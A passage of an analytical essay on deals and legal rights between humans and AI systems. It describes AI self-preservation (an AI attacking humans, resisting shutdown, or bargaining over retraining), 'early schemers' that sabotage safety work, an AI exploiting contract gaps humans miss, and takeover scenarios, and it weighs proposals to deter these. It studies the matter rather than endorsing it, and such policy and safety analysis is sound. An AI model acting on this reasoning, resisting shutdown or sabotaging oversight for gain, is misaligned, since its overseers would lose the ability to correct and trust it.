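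A peace treaty can't solve this, because a successful attacker would leave no court able to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably work either, because whatever humans give the AI comes out of their own payoff. With the numbers above, humans who exploit an obedient AI could leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500, and neither side would want to change its strategy. But if a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. The AI would want more than 1,000, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone.

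Trade creates value to share. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Suppose each side gains 3 if both perform. Without enforceable contracts, a side that took the other's goods and gave nothing would gain 5 and leave the other with 0, so neither would risk trading and each would get 1. If a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2 and both sides perform. The AI would also need rights that corporations already have, to own property and to sue people who harm it. Otherwise, humans could seize whatever it earned.

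A single trade earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue and an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than the attack would have brought.

This result depends on a long future of trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Even a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will stop is too high. They also assume that an attacker forfeits its past gains. If it could keep them, at least 1,667 trades would always have to remain.

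Trade also does not remove the danger of mutual fear. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. The paper's numbers imply how confident each side must be that the other will trade for trading to be its better choice.

| Trades each side expects | Total value to each | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | about 4% |

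Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for nothing. Because humans would be giving up that advantage, the grant would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for instance, have had less religious violence. In those cities, however, neither group could have made the other's labour worthless.

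### Would a far more capable AI still want to trade?

An AI could be better than people at everything and still gain by hiring them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable.

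This depends on which resources the AI lacks. If it needed more energy, which people also need to live, it might gain more by letting people starve than by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would have no reason to keep the peace if it could win a conflict at almost no loss to itself, or if its resources were unlimited. Contract rights therefore might postpone the problem of an AI with superior power, but they do not solve it.

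Rights could also make that problem worse by letting an AI grow rich enough to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that weak AIs would gain too little to become dangerous, and that overwhelmingly strong ones would win with or without rights. For AIs between these extremes, they think conflict is almost certain without rights, so rights can only delay it. They admit the delay could be disastrous if the AI used it to become unbeatable.

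One proposal is to attach duties to any rights AIs are given. The law might forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also require the AI to report how it uses its computing power. An AI that owned property could lose it for breaking these rules. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, because the breach might cause no immediate harm. The proposal would also deny AIs the right to privacy, to self-improvement and to copy themselves freely.

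The reply is convincing only if conflict is nearly certain when AIs lack rights. If a moderately powerful AI would have waited or cooperated anyway, giving it wealth adds a risk. The duties also have gaps. For example, a rule against buying political influence may not cover an AI that gives thousands of officials excellent free advice.

### What do gaps do to these bargains?

Salib and Goldstein assume that courts can enforce every trade, so the contracts in their model have no gaps. Suppose instead that some contracts contain a gap that only the AI sees, and that exploiting it gives the AI as much as cheating did without courts. In each of those trades, the AI then gets 5 and the human gets 0.

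| Share of trades with such a gap | AI's average gain | Human's average gain | Trades before humans have gained over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1,667 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2,084 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.5 | 3,334 |

Gaps in contracts give the AI more reason to keep trading and humans less reason to. If more than two-thirds of the contracts had gaps, humans would do better not to trade at all. But when trades are small, the human loses only 3 from each gap, and she can then refuse the next trade or ask for a better contract. She loses this advantage if she never notices the loss, or if the AI uses the same gap in every contract at once.

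Lenders could learn from Serta and rewrite their loans, but a side that has given up political control in a long bargain may not get to write another agreement. Suppose an AI agrees not to resist being shut down, and in return humans promise to run it again later on a tenth of the world's computing power. The parties would have to decide whether retraining counts as shutting down, whether a heavily altered copy is the same AI, and whether the tenth includes kinds of computer that nobody has invented yet.

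Taxes could also undo the small trades. If AIs lack political rights such as the vote, a government could tax an AI's property until its contracts were worthless. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have such rights. They point out that foreign companies can't vote either, yet governments rarely tax them that heavily, because they would lose the benefits of trade. That incentive protects an AI only as long as people want what it sells.

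### Deals with an AI that may be working against its developer

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes a longer bargain with an "early schemer", an AI that has goals its developer did not want and quietly sabotages safety work, but has almost no chance of taking over. Such an AI expects more capable successors to replace it soon. It would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report security flaws it knows about. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that would further the AI's interests.

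Because an AI cannot sue, the foundation's trustees would make the contract on its behalf. The AI would have to trust mainly the trustees, not the developer. The developer would pay in full only after checking that the AI had kept its side. Much of the money would stay invested, perhaps for years, until people had better tools for working out what the AI had done and why. The delay would also give the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control, since it might not get paid if they lost control. The developer would train the AI on documents about the deal so that it knew about the deal while doing other work.

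The terms are very open. The AI could spend the money as it wished "as long as it isn't harmful". *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* similarly suggests promising to help AIs with whatever harmless things they want in the long term. Redwood Research considers leaving the precise terms to a future superintelligent AI, which would work out what a fair bargain would have been, together with a "truth commission". A far more capable judge would then fill the gaps in the contract. Neither side would have to foresee everything now, but whoever controlled that judge would effectively hold the residual control rights.

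The most direct objection is that an AI would break its word. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It) considers a deal in which humans let an AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a share of the universe's resources. It predicts that the AI would not hand over that share, because it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. Redwood Research's proposal largely avoids this problem, because the AI performs first and does not gain power by signing. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is more vulnerable to it, since their AI keeps trading as its abilities grow. They rely on the AI's self-interest instead of its honour, which works only as long as the AI gains more from trading than from attacking.

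One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* also points out that sceptics may not believe an AI's evidence of its own misalignment. The commenter suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. But paying for admissions could attract AIs that had never sabotaged anything, so Redwood Research would probably pay only those that really were scheming and could help.

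### When humans write the promise

When a developer makes a contract with its AI, the humans may see more of the contract's gaps than the AI does. The developer drafts the terms and can largely control what the AI sees, and the AI can't insist on a clause about something hidden from it. The developer also keeps whatever the AI reveals in the negotiation, while the AI forgets it by default. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AIs in tests, so an AI might reasonably doubt that an offer is real.

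Humans could also reinterpret a promise after the AI had performed. They might decide that the cause it chose was harmful, or that an honest mistake was sabotage. A court would protect the AI by reading ambiguous terms against the humans who drafted them, but only if the trustees were willing to sue and the court would hear the case.

Some people worry that humans could never take back rights they had granted to AIs too early. Salib and Goldstein answer that after a frightening enough event, people would probably unite against the AIs, and the rights would not stop them. This may reassure humans, but it unintentionally gives an AI another reason for doubt. To the AI, it amounts to an unwritten exception in every contract, with humans deciding when it applies. Rights that are easier to withdraw in an emergency can do less to prevent one, because AIs have less reason to rely on them.

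Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies never deceive AIs about deals, and always tell the truth in any message that contains a special "honesty string". It also favors simple policies because it is easier to tell whether they apply. A simple promise leaves the stronger side less room to reinterpret it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* would prioritize deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. That is sensible, but it excludes much of what humans most want to buy, because nobody can yet verify that an AI has stopped all sabotage.

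### Would it be better to keep a company liable?

Most customers would be better off contracting with the company that runs an AI than with the AI itself. A company usually has assets and an address, and its liability gives it a reason to watch what its AI does. An AI that owned almost nothing could lose in court and be unable to pay, so a company might prefer to let such an AI sign its riskiest contracts. A customer can also sue a company without first settling whether an AI can mean what it says. Lingwall and Hyde (2025), in *Pure Imagination*, suggest that tort law, which compensates people for harm whether or not they had a contract, may work better for some AI agreements, where the parties barely agreed on anything and the law and facts are very uncertain.

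Making the AI a party to the contract would make it easier for a customer like the shop owner to prove what the seller knew. If a company sells her a program, she may have to show that the company knew what its AI had noticed. If the AI were the seller, whatever it noticed would be the seller's own knowledge. She would still have to prove that the AI had noticed the gap and that the law required it to tell her.

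Salib and Goldstein think that rules aimed only at humans will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting AIs own property while keeping their developers liable for every contract. But a developer that had to pay for an AI's bad bargains would want the power to veto them or shut the AI down, and in Salib and Goldstein's model that power gives the AI a reason to attack. Contracts made through a foundation would avoid some of this difficulty, because existing law would hold the human trustees responsible for them. Developers could try this first with small payments to current models, for work that both sides can check within days.
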